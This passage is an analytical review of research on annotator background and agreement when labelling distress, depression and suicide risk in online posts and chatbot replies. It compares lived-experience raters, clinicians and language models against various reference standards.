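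Several models nonetheless matched the in-group's pooled labels better than a typical member of the group did. GPT-5 scored 0.615 on F1 averaged over the three severity levels, while the median in-group rater scored 0.567. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because pooling smooths out individual quirks and each human rater was compared with a label pooled from one fewer person. Even so, members of a community were not especially good at predicting what that community would say.

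The researchers then tried to get the open-weight models to judge posts as insiders would, by naming the forum and asking the model to answer as one of its members. In another version, they added example posts with the community's labels. Scores generally rose by 2 to 8 points out of 100, mainly for the smaller models. In every community, the models overrated fewer posts but underrated more. In the women's forum, the share of underrated posts rose from 8% to 17%. In the men's forum, the increase in underrating outweighed the decrease in overrating, so total error rose.

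One veteran's post shows how the correction can go too far. The writer felt guilty about receiving disability benefits without having seen combat, and mentioned thoughts that hinted at self-harm. The in-group rated the post "mild". Qwen3 rated it "moderate+" without the community prompt, but "none" with the prompt and examples. Its written reasoning in the second case compared the post to a routine question about benefits, though such reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

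### Having an experience and recalling it

Researchers who group raters by background assume that background influences raters while they read. Munir and colleagues tested this assumption in their hate-speech experiment. Each of the 104 participants rated ten short posts on one topic (immigration, religion or gender), using a five-point scale from "not harmful" to "clearly harmful".

The researchers varied more than recruitment. Among both the people with direct experience and those without it, some went through a preparation stage designed to bring their experience to mind. They read about a local dispute, such as a heated town meeting over housing for migrants, and then a chatbot asked them up to five questions about their own lives. The software turned their answers into a short first-person story, which stayed available on screen while they rated the posts. The others went straight to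 the rating task. Average harm ratings, where 5 is the most harmful, were as follows:

| Participants | Recalled their experience first | Went straight to rating |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited for direct experience | 3.16 | 2.88 |
| Recruited for lacking it | 3.08 | 2.68 |

Preparation raised the average rating from 2.78 to 3.12 (p = .029). Recruiting people for direct experience made no significant difference (p = .61), although the people recruited this way said that the posts felt more relevant to them. With only 52 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of recruitment.

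Preparation also made people disagree more. Krippendorff's alpha fell from 0.111 to 0.066, both very low. Entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same rating and about 2.32 bits when ratings are spread evenly over five options, rose from 1.88 to 2.05. Alpha fell for the posts on religion and gender but rose slightly for those on immigration, the topic with the most participants.

Another possible explanation for the higher ratings is that participants did what they thought the researchers wanted. Someone who has just spent several minutes discussing their background, and can see their own story beside the posts, may guess that they are supposed to find harm. The other group's introduction did not mention lived experience. Munir and colleagues concede this possibility, but argue that if participants were all trying to please the researchers, their ratings should have converged, and instead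 they disagreed more.

That argument is not decisive, because some people try harder to please than others. If half of the participants had raised their ratings to please and the rest had ignored the hint, disagreement would also have grown. The posts about gender are better evidence, because their average rating barely changed (2.94 without preparation, 2.88 with it) but the entropy of their ratings rose more than for any other subject. Some people seem to have raised their ratings while others lowered them, which pressure to find harm would not readily produce. A stronger experiment would give the comparison group an equally long conversation about something unrelated.

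Participants' written reasons also changed. In a sample of 240 reasons, about half of those from prepared participants drew on their own experience, group membership or knowledge of how people use certain phrases, compared with a fifth of the other participants' reasons. Some participants used their background to justify a lower rating. Two of the 12 prepared participants in the sample gave formulaic answers, ending all ten of their reasons with the same sentence.

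It is unknown whether these findings carry over to distress. Raters of harm judge what a statement does to a group of people, while raters of distress judge the state of the person who wrote it. The researchers also chose posts on which raters' background was likely to matter, so they regard their effects as an upper limit. Still, if a study recruits people with a history of depression and finds no difference in their ratings, it may be because they did not have their illness in mind.

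### The same description, read with and without a history of depression

The evidence so far concerns social identity and experience of a social issue. Experience of illness could affect labels differently. Veterans share a culture and ways of talking, but people who have been depressed may have little else in common. But they know what the condition feels like, and they may still have symptoms that affect how they read the text.

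In an experiment reported in *Label matters*, Kulwicka, Rusowicz and Gasiorowska (2025) gave 766 people who had experienced depression and 760 who had not the same description of a woman named Alex. Alex sleeps badly, is tired most of the day, can no longer concentrate on books and feels guilty about being irritable with her partner. Her symptoms meet the diagnostic criteria for a depressive episode. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely she was to have depression and how likely she was to have a medical condition.

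Personal experience had a clear but small effect on the depression ratings, accounting for about 2% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. The written results omit which group rated higher. After adjustment for how likely they thought depression was, people with experience of depression were slightly less inclined to say that Alex had a medical condition (68.9 against 71.4). Both groups responded in much the same way when the story included the word "depression" or a doctor's diagnosis.

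The study therefore provides little evidence that people who have been depressed read a description of depression radically differently. But Alex is a fairly clear case, and differences may be larger when the signs are ambiguous, as in the post about night shifts. Participants judged whether Alex was ill, and two people can agree on that while disagreeing about how badly she is doing.

Papageorgiou, Vermeulen and colleagues (2015), in *Do individuals with and without depression value depression differently?*, came closer to measuring severity. They surveyed 1,268 Dutch adults, of whom 200 scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, a common threshold for probable major depression. Three clinicians had sorted 30 descriptions of depressed states into mild, moderate and severe, and each participant read four of them.

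Participants imagined living in each described state for ten years and said how many of those years they would give up to be free of it. Someone who would give up three years assigns the state a value of 1 − 3/10, or 0.7, so lower values mean the state seems worse.

| State described | Average value: people with current depression | Average value: other people | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.693 | 0.776 | .007 |
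| Moderate | 0.653 | 0.709 | .080 |
| Severe | 0.604 | 0.659 | .111 |

For a mild state, people with depression would give up about 3.1 years and other people about 2.2, a difference of roughly ten months. The gaps for moderate and severe states are in the same direction and exceed the 0.05 that the researchers had set as meaningful, although the paper reports no discrepancy for those states. With only 200 depressed participants, the study may have been too small to confirm these gaps. Two earlier studies that Papageorgiou and colleagues cite also found that depressed people value depression more negatively than others do.

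If the same pattern held for labelling, annotators with depression would rate mild cases as more serious, and these are the posts on which raters most often hesitate. The pattern may not carry over, because participants judged how bad it would be to live in a state themselves and did not rate a stranger's writing. The study also grouped people by their symptoms over the previous two weeks, and 34.6% of the comparison group said they had had a depressive episode at some time. The results are therefore more about current depression than past depression, whereas an annotation project that asks for lived experience would usually accept either.

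### Why illness might raise or lower a rating

Raters with lived experience may label text differently because they are better at recognising distress. Aquilina and colleagues cite a 2002 meta-analysis by Elfenbein and Ambady, which found that people recognise emotions better in members of their own group. That finding supports a prediction about identity. Applying it to illness requires the assumption that depressed people express themselves in ways that others who have been depressed can recognise.

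In the Reddit study, one rater, a mother, wrote that she felt more confident about posts describing feelings she had had herself, such as anxiety, though this does not show that her ratings were more accurate. Familiarity also does not always raise a rating. Another rater, a father who had been through many of the same problems, considered them fleeting because his own were long past.

Depression might also distort how an annotator reads a post. Psychologists call the tendency to interpret ambiguous situations negatively *negative interpretation bias*. An annotator with this bias might decide that the night-shift worker is withdrawing from family when they are only short of sleep. But a person who takes a dark view of their own life might not take the same view of a stranger's post, and a bias that comes with current symptoms might disappear on recovery.

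The Dutch survey by Papageorgiou and colleagues provides some indirect evidence. It measured self-compassion and dysfunctional attitudes, such as the belief that failing at work makes someone a failure as a person. People with more dysfunctional attitudes and less self-compassion gave mild depression worse values. This held equally in both groups, so the researchers concluded that such attitudes did not explain the gap between the groups.

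That conclusion does not follow from the test. Even if harsh attitudes lower everyone's valuations by the same amount, they could produce part of the gap, because depressed participants held more of them. To find out, the researchers would need to check whether the gap shrinks among people with similar attitudes. So the survey doesn't show whether depressed participants knew better how bad mild depression is or whether their own depression made it seem worse.

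People also differ in what they count as a disorder. In *Effects of diagnostic labels on perceptions of marginal cases of mental ill-health*, Altmann, Fleischer and colleagues (2024) discuss "concept creep", in which terms such as "trauma" and "depression" gradually widen to cover milder problems. In their first experiment, 261 people read about three characters with marginal symptoms. Readers thought professional treatment more suitable when the text named a diagnosis, rating it 4.13 on average on a five-point scale, against 3.81 when no diagnosis was given. This held for depression and bipolar disorder but not for anxiety. An annotator who recognises their own past depression in a post may mentally supply the diagnosis and could respond in a similar way.

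Altmann and colleagues also cite a finding that people with broader concepts of mental disorder were more likely to diagnose themselves, even at the same level of distress. This makes comparisons by illness harder to interpret, because a recruitment form that asks "Have you ever had depression?" may select people who already apply the word broadly. If they gave higher severity labels, the cause could be their concept of disorder rather than their experience. Researchers could reduce this problem by measuring how broadly people define disorder and by separating those with a professional diagnosis from those without one.

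Surveys find that experience of depression is associated with different beliefs about it. In a national survey, *Public Beliefs and Attitudes towards Depression in Italy* (2013), people who had been depressed were more likely to call it a common illness, while those who had not were more likely to see it as a personal weakness. *The Depression Schema* (Thibodeau, Fein and colleagues, 2015) found that individual differences such as personal experience and political ideology shaped American readers' beliefs about depression more than the label in the text did. Knowing someone with a disorder may matter too. In *Correct recognition and continuum belief of mental disorders* (2017), nursing students with affected friends or relatives believed more strongly that symptoms lie on a continuum with ordinary experience.

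None of these beliefs implies a particular severity label. A person who sees depression as a commonplace illness may notice it sooner, or may be less alarmed by it. Someone who places symptoms on a continuum could read the night-shift post as the start of depression or as ordinary tiredness. Severe illness might even narrow a person's concept of what is serious, so that an annotator who once spent months unable to get out of bed compares every post with that period and chooses "mild" more often. That would be a threshold difference in the opposite direction from the one the Dutch results suggest.

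### Getting used to distressing material

Repeated contact with distress might also dull people's reactions to it. Similarly, patients with a physical illness often rate their own condition less negatively than the public does, partly because they adapt to it, although not every study finds this. The Dutch results show the opposite, so adaptation to physical illness is a poor guide to depression.

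The best available evidence on habituation to online material comes from a UK survey about suicide. In *Navigating Suicide-Related Online Content in Individuals With Lived Experience of Suicidality*, Greaves, Katsampa and colleagues (2026) analysed answers that 713 people gave in 2021 and early 2022. Of those who said whether they had had suicidal thoughts, about 85% had. The survey asked respondents how suicide-related content had affected them, but did not ask them to rate the writers' distress.

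People with broadly similar histories described very different effects. Of 338 who answered, 37% said such content had sometimes or often stopped them from attempting suicide, and 20% said it had contributed to an attempt. More than half of those asked said it had worsened their mood. Some found it helpful because they felt less alone.

People who first found the content by accident more often felt shocked or unsettled, while those who had looked for it more often felt comforted or that they belonged. This difference may partly reflect what they saw, since searchers more often found information about methods and people who found the content by accident more often saw news stories or prevention messages. People who had attempted suicide were more likely to have searched for the content than people who had only had suicidal thoughts.

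Reactions also changed over time. At the first encounter, 51% of 276 respondents reacted negatively and 11% positively, and the rest had mixed feelings. Their reactions to recent encounters were more often positive or mixed. Greaves and colleagues suggest familiarity and desensitisation as possible reasons, but did not test either. People may also have learned to avoid the worst material, or may remember their first encounter as more shocking than it was. People with current suicidal thoughts were advised not to take part, so the survey probably under-represents the people most affected by such content.

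Annotators can also feel less upset by a post without thinking its writer is less at risk. Someone who has read hundreds of suicidal posts might stay calm and still recognise danger quickly. If habituation affects labels, it could affect any annotator who works through a long batch, whatever their history. Researchers could test for this by showing annotators some posts both early and late in the task. They could then check whether the second rating is lower and whether the drop is larger for people who have been suicidal.

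## Whether professional training produces a common standard

Clinicians can disagree even about patients they have met, although developers who want reliable labels often hire them on the assumption that training has given them a shared standard. In field trials of the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, researchers tested whether repeat assessments of the same patient led to the same diagnosis. Agreement corrected for chance (kappa) ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, cite these results as a reason not to expect high agreement from clinicians who see only text.

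### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot replies

Jafari and colleagues studied chatbot replies rather than posts by distressed people. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, heavy drinking or ADHD. The messages varied in severity and in how openly the user described the problem. Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) answered each message, producing 360 replies.

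Three certified psychiatrists, with 4, 8 and 13 years of clinical experience, scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors. They first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, scoring practice examples and discussing their differences. They then scored the replies alone, without knowing which model had written each one. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for about an hour.

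In the interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities. One looked first for anything that could harm the user and was fairly content with a reply that did no harm. Another cared most about whether the reply would lead the user to seek help and counted a safe but cold reply as a failure. The third stressed that advice suited to one cultural community may be wrong for another.

The table gives their average scores, labelled by these priorities, with two measures of agreement. A score of 5 is always best, so on the two harm factors it means no harm.

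| Factor | ICC (one rater) | Krippendorff's alpha | Safety | Help-seeking | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
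| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every factor had an ICC below 0.40, which is poor under the guideline the researchers adopted. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the reliability only to between 0.22 and 0.56.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies to users with psychosis, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When they rated replies that might support suicidal thoughts on a five-point scale, their scores differed from the mean of the three by an average of 0.60 points. The average was also 0.60 for hallucinations, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.56 for delusions, but 0.46 for ADHD. Jafari and colleagues write that suicide and self-harm produced the most disagreement, although their figures show marginally more for hallucinations.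 The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but only 0.14 points.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, and that further calibration would not reconcile them. If so, averaging their scores would train a chatbot towards a standard that none of them holds.

### What lies behind the low agreement

Agreement was lowest on boundaries, which covers how clearly a reply explains the chatbot's limits and when the user needs professional help. The psychiatrist who stressed culture gave 332 of the 360 replies (92%) a score of 2. An ICC depends on raters' scores rising and falling together across replies, so it falls towards zero when one rater's scores hardly vary, even if that rater has good reason to keep giving the same score.

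The negative alpha is also less dramatic than it looks, because a fixed gap between raters is enough to produce one. Jafari and colleagues take it to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low. But suppose two raters gave every reply a 4 and a third gave every reply a 2. No two raters would rank any pair of replies in opposite orders, yet two of the three pairs of scores for each reply would differ, compared with four in nine pairs drawn at random from all the scores. Observed disagreement would be 1.5 times the level expected by chance, so alpha would be 1 − 1.5, or −0.5.

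The paper also reports that the culture-minded psychiatrist gave a 2 for boundaries to 96% of the replies that the safety-minded psychiatrist gave a 4. However, the culture-minded psychiatrist also gave a 2 to 89% of the other replies, so the two psychiatrists' scores had little to do with each other.

The written scale may have caused some of this gap. Level 2 describes a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans. Level 4 requires the reply to state the chatbot's role clearly and to recommend professional care when the user needs it. Many replies could fit neither level, such as one that suggests seeing a doctor and does not overstep, but never mentions being an AI. The culture-minded psychiatrist gave high marks only when the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The safety-minded one was satisfied if the reply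 did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

One more sentence in the instructions could have settled how to score such a reply, but not whether chatbots ought to give the reminder. The two psychiatrists do seem to differ in principle on that question. Jafari and colleagues warn that longer calibration can produce conformity instead of independent judgement. Still, a single 90-minute session is little time to establish a shared rule. Park and colleagues' two Korean experts revised their guide after each batch of posts and agreed with each other far more closely.

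The boundaries factor does not explain all of the disagreement. On correctness, the help-seeking and culture-minded psychiatrists had almost identical averages (3.78 and 3.79), and the third psychiatrist's average was not far from theirs, yet the ICC was only 0.20. This may be partly because most of the replies scored well, particularly on harm. When texts differ little, even small disagreements between raters produce a low ICC.

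Jafari and colleagues also describe their harm scales inconsistently. Their results section treats higher scores as indicating more harm. They therefore describe the culture-minded psychiatrist, with averages of 4.73 and 4.78, as seeing the replies as both the most harmful and the least adequate, and they treat this as evidence of a unified outlook. But in the rating guide in their appendix, higher scores mean less harm. A severity score of 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely, and 5 means no foreseeable harm. The guide's wording appeared beside every reply during scoring, so the psychiatrists presumably followed it.

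On that reading, the help-seeking psychiatrist saw the most harm in the replies and the culture-minded psychiatrist saw the least. But the culture-minded psychiatrist also gave the lowest marks for empathy and boundaries, and had the lowest average over the six quality factors (3.27). The safety-minded psychiatrist had the highest (4.14). The three still disagree, but they no longer fall on a simple scale from lenient to strict, so adding a fixed amount to one person's scores across all the factors would not bring them into line.

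The study had only one psychiatrist per outlook, so differences in their scores could come from outlook or from individual habits. Each psychiatrist scored each reply only once, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement would recur if they scored them again. Jafari and colleagues call their result an "existence proof" and say that other panels need to repeat the study. They also say that the psychiatrists' views on whether people should use AI for mental-health support influenced their scores. Agreement could be higher on posts, because rating a post does not require a psychiatrist to decide what a chatbot is for.

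### Agreement within one department

Agreement was much higher in *Beyond the Flag*, the suicide-risk benchmark from September 2026. Its 516 posts come from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis. Jungjin Kim, a psychiatrist at McLean Hospital near Boston, wrote the severity scale and labelled every post. The scale has four levels:

- *Indicator*: the post mentions suicide but shows no clear risk to the writer, for example because the writer is worried about a friend.
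- *Ideation*: the writer is hopeless or wishes not to exist, but has no specific plan.
- *Behavior*: the writer is considering a method, has access to one, or shows other signs of intent.
- *Attempt*: the writer describes a past or imminent attempt, or is in acute crisis.

To check the labels, Kim and two other psychiatrists from the same department separately rated 20 posts chosen at random. The two colleagues had only the written scale, with no training session or practice posts. Each pair gave the same label to 17 or 18 of the 20 posts and never differed by more than one level. Quadratically weighted kappa was between 0.938 and 0.957. The penalty for a disagreement in this measure grows with the square of the distance between labels, so a difference of one level counts a ninth as much as a difference of three.

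Shared training may explain some of this. The psychiatrists routinely assess suicide risk, and Kim based the scale on the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a widely used clinical tool. But they also work in the same place, where they see similar patients, follow the same hospital procedures and discuss difficult cases, so they may have settled on similar thresholds long before they rated the Reddit posts. Kim also recruited the other two. Psychiatrists from another hospital or country might read the same scale differently.

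The task was probably easier too, because whether someone has mentioned a method or written a note is more a matter of fact than whether a reply is empathetic. The researchers had also favoured posts from under-represented parts of the scale, so the benchmark covers a wide range of severity. That tends to raise kappa, just as the similarity of the chatbot replies tends to lower an ICC.

The check also covered only 20 posts. About one in ten posts in the benchmark is labelled "ideation", so a random 20 would contain about two. The researchers say that even trained professionals may disagree on where passive suicidal thoughts end and general distress begins. They describe the check as evidence that other clinicians can understand the scale, and say that the remaining 496 labels depend on one person's judgement.

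Kim also wrote the prompt containing the language models' instructions for applying the scale. With this prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 achieved an average F1 of 0.562 across the four levels, and Claude Fable 5, a more capable model, achieved 0.520. OpenAI's moderation service, which flags harmful content and was not designed to grade risk, scored 0.395.

Kim finished the scale and the prompt before labelling any posts, so the labels could not have influenced the prompt. But all three reflect one person's understanding of risk, which may explain some of the models' advantage. The researchers acknowledge that a higher score means closer agreement with Kim, not necessarily a more correct judgement. They tried three wordings of the prompt with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the scores differed by only about 0.02. Every version defined the levels, so the comparison does not show how much Kim's definitions helped.

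Agreement was also high in *Identifying subtypes of suicidality*, for which raters assigned 75 emergency psychiatric cases to subtypes. ICCs ranged from 0.83 to 0.96 across the four subtypes. The raters were judging the kind of suicidality, such as one driven by depressive thinking or by upheaval in a person's life, not how serious it was.

A shared guide and time to discuss it may matter as much to agreement as a shared profession. In *FigSIM* (Chen, Carrotte and colleagues, 2026), one annotator from psychology and one from computing rated the severity of suicidal content in 900 memes. They had first completed two pilot rounds, with meetings to resolve disagreements and refine the guide. Their kappa was 0.65, about the same as that of the clinical psychologists who rated depression in tweets for AlHamed and colleagues. One pair is too few to generalize about psychologists or computer scientists,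 but the result shows that people can reach moderately high agreement without the same training.

### What a clinical reader rejected

In 2024, a clinically trained reader rejected many existing labels for anhedonia, the loss of interest or pleasure that is a core symptom of depression. The labels came from PRIMATE, a dataset of 2,003 posts from a Reddit forum for people seeking help with depression. Five crowdworkers had marked which of the nine PHQ-9 symptoms appeared in each post. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.67 at first and 0.85 after mental-health professionals became involved, though the dataset's creators did not explain what the professionals did.

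In *Your Model Is Not Predicting Depression Well And That Is Why*, Milintsevich, Sirts and Dias (2024) became suspicious when models trained on the PRIMATE dataset gave unstable results for anhedonia. One of the three, a clinical psychology intern, reread 170 posts. The intern marked anhedonia as "mentioned" if the post touched on it without showing how long it lasted or how intense it was, and as "answerable" if there was clear evidence. Kappa between the original labels and the intern's was 0.09 for "mentioned" and 0.03 for "answerable". Of the posts labelled in PRIMATE as showing anhedonia, the intern found any mention of it in 27% and clear evidence in 9%.

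Two examples show how the intern distinguished a mention of anhedonia from clear evidence of it. One writer had no drive and would probably not have appreciated things even if they had gone well. The intern counted this only as a mention because nothing in the post showed that the writer had once felt differently. Another writer used to spend hours on YouTube and Reddit to escape problems but no longer enjoyed it, which was clear evidence of a loss. By this standard, the night-shift worker who "watched the same film twice" gave no clear sign of anhedonia, though a crowdworker might well have marked it.

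The intern thought many of the rejected posts described inner tension, which is a separate symptom on another depression scale. In 18 of the 170 posts, the writer was describing someone else's symptoms.

Milintsevich and colleagues present the result as a warning about annotators without clinical knowledge. The evidence for that is mixed, because professionals also had some part in the original labels. The two sets of labels also used slightly different definitions. PRIMATE's label recorded whether a post showed a lack of interest or pleasure, while the intern's stricter label required evidence that the writer had lost interest or pleasure. This difference cannot fully explain the disagreement, because agreement was almost as low on the looser label.

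The choice of posts probably didn't distort the result much. The team selected posts on which a model had made at least one mistake across the nine symptoms, but these made up 170 of the 200 posts set aside for checking models. A bigger weakness is that the intern was the only reader. The intern's definition clearly changed the labels, but a second clinician might have changed them differently.

### Psychiatrists, nurses, social workers and psychologists

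Comparisons between professions mostly come from suicide-risk assessment, where clinicians judge written cases or actors playing patients. The review *How is suicide risk assessed in healthcare settings in the UK* reports evidence that doctors assign higher risk than nurses. Psychiatrists are also more likely than nurses to treat a patient's diagnosis as a predictor of suicide, which suggests that the two professions differ in the cues they use as well as in their thresholds.

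Psychiatrists and nurses are also inconsistent in their own judgements. The review describes a study by Paterson and colleagues in which both groups judged the same cases twice. The two ratings differed significantly for 42% of the psychiatrists and 78% of the nurses. So when a doctor and a nurse label a post differently, some of the difference might come from each rater's own inconsistency.

Training may make each clinician's judgements more consistent without giving clinicians a common standard. *Comparing structured versus unstructured suicide risk assessment across health professionals*, a study protocol, describes an earlier experiment with trained psychotherapists and psychology students. Agreement between raters was low in both groups. When raters judged the same case again, the psychotherapists were moderately consistent with their earlier judgements and the students less so.

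Raters in that experiment agreed more on low-risk and high-risk cases than on moderate ones. A platform that acts on every post labelled moderate or higher therefore has its cut-off where agreement is weakest. The study's planners say they know of no published study that directly compares licensed mental-health professionals, psychiatry residents and psychology students with other health workers and the general public.

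A structured checklist can produce high agreement, but the benefit varies from item to item. *Interrater reliability of the violence risk assessment checklist for youth* reports ratings of written cases by 33 doctors and psychologists and 106 staff from other professions, who rated a young person's risk of violence rather than distress. On two items, the ICC was 0.94 and 0.98 among doctors and psychologists, compared with 0.68 and 0.72 among other staff. On a third item, the other staff agreed more (0.74 against 0.62), and on a fourth neither group agreed much (0.10 and 0.21). The intervals are wide, so these differences are uncertain. If doctors and psychologists cannot rate an item consistently, the item itself may be poor.

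Peer workers, whom services employ partly for their own experience of mental illness, are almost absent from this research. A survey of German hospital staff, discussed below, included 3 peer workers among 218 people. They would be particularly useful to study because they combine lived experience with regular contact with other people in distress.

### Clinicians' own illness

Clinicians and people with lived experience overlap heavily, although many studies contrast the two groups. *The Social Drama of Mental Health Professionals* cites a UK project in which 53% of mental-health professionals had experienced mental-health difficulties, a US survey of 101 professionals in which 75% had a history of mental illness, and a German study in which more than 84% had been through a mental-health crisis. People with such a history may be more willing to answer these surveys, and "crisis" is a broader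 term than "illness". Even so, a dataset labelled by clinicians probably contains many labels from people who have been ill.

In *Lived experiences matter*, Ponew, Brieger and colleagues (2023) asked whether clinicians' own mental-health history changes how they think about mental illness. They surveyed 218 staff in psychiatric hospital departments in Berlin and Brandenburg, mainly nurses, doctors and psychologists, of whom 126 said they had been depressed. All the staff rated how far biology, psychological stress and social conditions cause mental disorders, and said whether they thought everyone experiences mental crises to some degree.

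Staff who had been depressed differed only slightly from those who had not. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Past depression had a correlation of 0.15 with belief in psychological causes, or about 2% of the variation, 0.07 with belief in social causes, and 0.01 with belief in biological causes. Staff who had been depressed were slightly less inclined to regard depression and burnout as separate conditions (−0.14).

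Ponew and colleagues put more weight on how these beliefs are related. Among staff who had been depressed, those who felt more vulnerable to mental crises believed more strongly in psychological and social causes. Among staff who had not, those who felt more vulnerable believed less strongly in biological causes. The evidence that the two groups differ is mainly that some links were statistically significant in one group but not the other, which can happen by chance in samples of 126 and 92.

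Clinicians believed in biological causes almost equally whether or not they had been depressed (the correlation was 0.01). Mad in America's *Lived Experience Affects Mental Health Professionals’ Approach* made the finding sound stronger, reporting that clinicians who had been depressed tended to see psychological and social causes, while those who had not took a biological approach.

Survey respondents did not rate the severity of any case. Ponew and colleagues suggest that clinicians' beliefs may affect how they treat patients, but two psychiatrists could give the night-shift post the same label even if one blames overwork for depression and the other blames genes. *What Is the Value of Lived Experience Within Mental Health Professionals* likewise describes effects on professionals' attitudes, values and motivation, which are different from severity ratings.

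### Trauma and the loss of a patient

The evidence on trauma is better. Regehr, LeBlanc and colleagues (2015), in *Suicide Risk Assessments*, had 34 experienced social workers and 37 social work students in Canada interview two actors for 15 minutes each. One actor played Karolina, a young person in a sudden crisis, and the other played Margaret, a depressed middle-aged woman whose partner was abusing her. After each interview, participants decided whether the patient needed to be in hospital because of an imminent risk of suicide, and then completed three standard risk scales.

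Thirty per cent of participants would have sent Karolina to hospital, and 63% would have sent Margaret. If they disagreed simply because some were more cautious than others, those who wanted Karolina in hospital should also have been more likely to want Margaret there. Regehr and colleagues found no significant association between the two decisions. With only 71 participants, the study could have missed a modest association, but the result gives little support to the idea that general caution explains the disagreement.

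About 31% of participants had worked with a patient who died by suicide, including just over half of the experienced social workers. This experience was not significantly associated with their decisions about hospitalization. It may still matter, since only about 22 participants had this experience, and the yes-or-no question counted a death last month the same as one twenty years ago.

Participants with more current symptoms of trauma, such as intrusive memories and avoidance, gave lower risk scores to Margaret on two of the three scales and to Karolina on one. The correlations were between −0.24 and −0.32, so symptoms accounted for roughly 6% to 10% of the variation in those scores. Burnout and general stress showed no such relationship.

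The result needs some caution because the researchers examined 30 correlations between participants' distress and their risk scores, and one or two would be expected to reach significance by chance. Three were significant, though all three involved trauma symptoms and pointed the same way. The researchers had earlier found that child-welfare workers with more trauma symptoms were less likely to judge a child at risk of abuse. In the newer study, however, trauma symptoms did not predict whether participants would send either patient to hospital.

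This result is the opposite of what the Dutch survey might suggest, since people with current depression in that survey considered mild depression worse than others did. Regehr and colleagues suggest that traumatised clinicians may ask fewer questions about suicide, overlook some signs, or tolerate more risk. Asking fewer questions could not explain differences between annotators, who all read the same text. The other two could, and they would affect a dataset differently, because overlooking signs is a cue difference and tolerating more risk is a threshold difference.

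Age also mattered, but only for Karolina. Younger participants were less likely to think that she needed to be in hospital. Regehr and colleagues suggest that people closer to her age saw her distress as a normal reaction that would pass. Similarly, the veterans on Reddit gave a lower label than outsiders did to a comrade's reaction to fireworks. But most of the younger participants were students, so inexperience could also explain the age difference.

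Losing a patient to suicide may affect clinicians' confidence more than their ratings. In *Suicide-Related Knowledge and Attitudes among a Sample of Mental Health Professionals*, 37% of participants had lost a patient to suicide, and those who had not were less confident in their training and skills with suicidal patients. But confidence would not help a developer choose between conflicting labels. Regehr, Bogo and LeBlanc studied clinicians who appraised risk differently and found that they were equally confident whichever course of action they recommended.

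## What could show which label is right

Researchers need an *external criterion* to show that a label is correct, because agreement and confidence cannot show this. An external criterion is evidence about the writer's state that does not come from the annotators, such as the writer's own account, a questionnaire, a clinical interview or what happens to the writer later. For chatbot replies, researchers can also ask recipients whether they found the reply helpful. Each of these measures something slightly different from the distress in a post.

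### How a panel can agree and be wrong

Suppose ten people label the night-shift post "mild" because the writer claims to be "just tired", but the writer is hiding depression. All ten labels are then wrong, even though the raters agree. An eleventh rater would probably not help, because they would see the same words.

A simple model makes the problem clearer. Each rating is the sum of three parts:

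rating = t + s + e

Here t is the writer's actual distress, s is the error that the text causes in every reader, and e is the individual reader's own error. If the three vary independently, the correlation between two readers is:

(var t + var s) / (var t + var s + var e)

Shared error is in the numerator, so it raises agreement just as real distress does. If real distress (t) and shared error (s) each have a variance of 1 and individual error (e) has a variance of 0.5, two readers' ratings correlate at 0.80, which looks respectable. But each reader's ratings correlate with the writer's actual distress at only 0.63. Even the average of a thousand readers' ratings would reach only about 0.71, because averaging removes individual errors but not the shared one.

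Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, found a similar pattern in ordinary social-media posts that combined text and an image. They asked each post's author which emotion it expressed, then had three readers judge each of 1,440 posts. Readers agreed with one another with an average F1 of 0.57, but with the author at only 0.47. The majority vote of the three readers agreed with the author at 0.48, barely better than a single reader.

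Missing context explains some of the shared error. Each post's author had described the event behind it, and the readers guessed what that event was. Their guesses resembled one another more than they resembled the author's description. F1 for emotion was 0.61 in the quarter of cases where the guess was closest to the author's description and 0.34 in the quarter where it was furthest. Similarly, A and B might agree about the night-shift post if they knew why the writer had stopped answering a sister's calls.

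### The writer's own account

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* found that readers demographically similar to a post's writer were only slightly better at identifying the writer's emotions. In the study, 123 people labelled 729 of their own posts, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Measured against those labels, readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race had an average F1 of 0.32, and readers who differed on at least two of these had 0.28. Five language models voting together scored 0.40, although the similar readers did about as well or better on sadness and grief. The study did not compare readers by whether they had lived through what the writer described.

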